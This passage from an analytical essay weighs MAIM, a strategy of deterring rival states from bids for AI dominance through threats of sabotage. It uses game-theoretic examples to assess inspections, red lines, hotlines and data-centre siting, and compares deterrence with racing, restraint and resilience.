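Mattsson and colleagues study AI advice, not states, and they prove only that such games exist. But inspections of data centres could create the same problem. States with harmless or well-defended projects would have reason to let inspectors in, so other states would take a refusal as a sign that a project was both dangerous and poorly defended. A state that refused only to protect trade secrets might be attacked for it. An agreement that fixed in advance what inspectors could see and report would reduce this danger, because a state could then refuse to show anything else without raising suspicion.

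Declared red lines could prevent a state from crossing one by mistake. They do less to show that the rival would enforce the line, because a government that would never strike has as much reason to declare one as a government that would. The declaration is better evidence if the government's leaders would suffer for backing down. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary consequences of this kind, such as damage to a country's reputation, would be enough to restrain a state that could gain dominance. Their doubt seems less justified for a state whose own survival gives it a reason to keep its word.

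A hotline makes escalation less likely, but this also makes sabotage less risky. In the earlier example, suppose a hotline cuts the highest plausible chance of war from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The worst-case loss from striking falls from 7 to 3.8, which is below the worst-case loss of 4 from waiting, so the maxmin rival now attacks the doubtful project. The hotline would prevent this if it also convinced the rival that the project was harmless. But a state making a bid would also claim its project was harmless, so the rival would probably want an inspection to confirm the message.

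Vulnerable siting has a similar drawback. Remote, unfortified data centres raise R and are visibly exposed. But if they reduce the rival's loss from carrying out sabotage from 3 to 2, the rival's threshold for striking falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Even a rival that acts on the midpoint of 0.25 would then attack. Of the four remedies, siting does the most to make sabotage effective but the least to limit it to real bids, so adopting it before reliable monitoring is in place would be risky.

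### The case for a rough deterrent

MAIM's defenders can reply that this test is too strict, because a threat that stops some bids may be worth having even if others go ahead, and every alternative also has uncertain probabilities.

The reply is strong when a state is likely to bid. Suppose such a state would gain 10 from success, and its loss from sabotage is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20. Its rival sabotages half of all bids, and the sabotage always works. The threat deters the state if it would lose more than 10, which is true half the time. Sabotage then stops half of the remaining bids, so only a quarter of would-be bids succeed. If the rival loses 10 when a bid succeeds and 3 when it sabotages one, with a 10 per cent chance that sabotage starts a war in which it loses another 40, its expected loss is 4.25. With no threat of sabotage, it would be 10.

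But most states may never make a bid, and the rival may attack some of them by mistake. If only one state in ten would bid without threats, the rival is better off under MAIM only if it attacks fewer than about 7.5 per cent of the states that hold back. This figure accounts for mistaken attacks also weakening deterrence. So the reply depends on how well governments can recognise a bid, although the accuracy it requires is much less demanding than a 99 per cent chance of successful sabotage.

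A rough deterrent looks fairly good compared with an unrestrained race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, while a race speeds them up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that a regime based on threats of sabotage would likely be safer than an international arms race, provided that each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. It adds that states might still build misaligned systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

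Besides racing, the alternatives to MAIM include restraint and resilience. Patell and Guest object that MAIM's defenders say states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence but do not consider whether a state could earn that trust. They argue that governments should compare restraint with the other strategies, but do not claim it is the best one. Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller propose resilience, which depends less on any single probability than MAIM does but would do little to stop a bid that really could bring dominance.

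Threats of sabotage might work best as support for an agreement. If sabotage takes three steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it has a 51 per cent chance of working. That is far too low to deter a state that could gain 10 and lose only 1, but well above the 32 per cent needed in Gan's example, where a state gains only a little more by cheating than by complying. The same threat could be enough to hold an agreement together if sabotage left a cheat no better off than an open race would. Both governments would first have to prefer the agreement to racing, and the threat would have to last as long as the pause.

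That may be difficult if AI projects become better protected. According to *Against racing to AGI*, better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage less and less feasible, leaving only the threat of missile strikes and a "dangerously unstable situation". In the earlier example, a maxmin rival that could not rule out a 20 per cent chance that a missile strike would start a war would not strike, even if the bid was certain to succeed.
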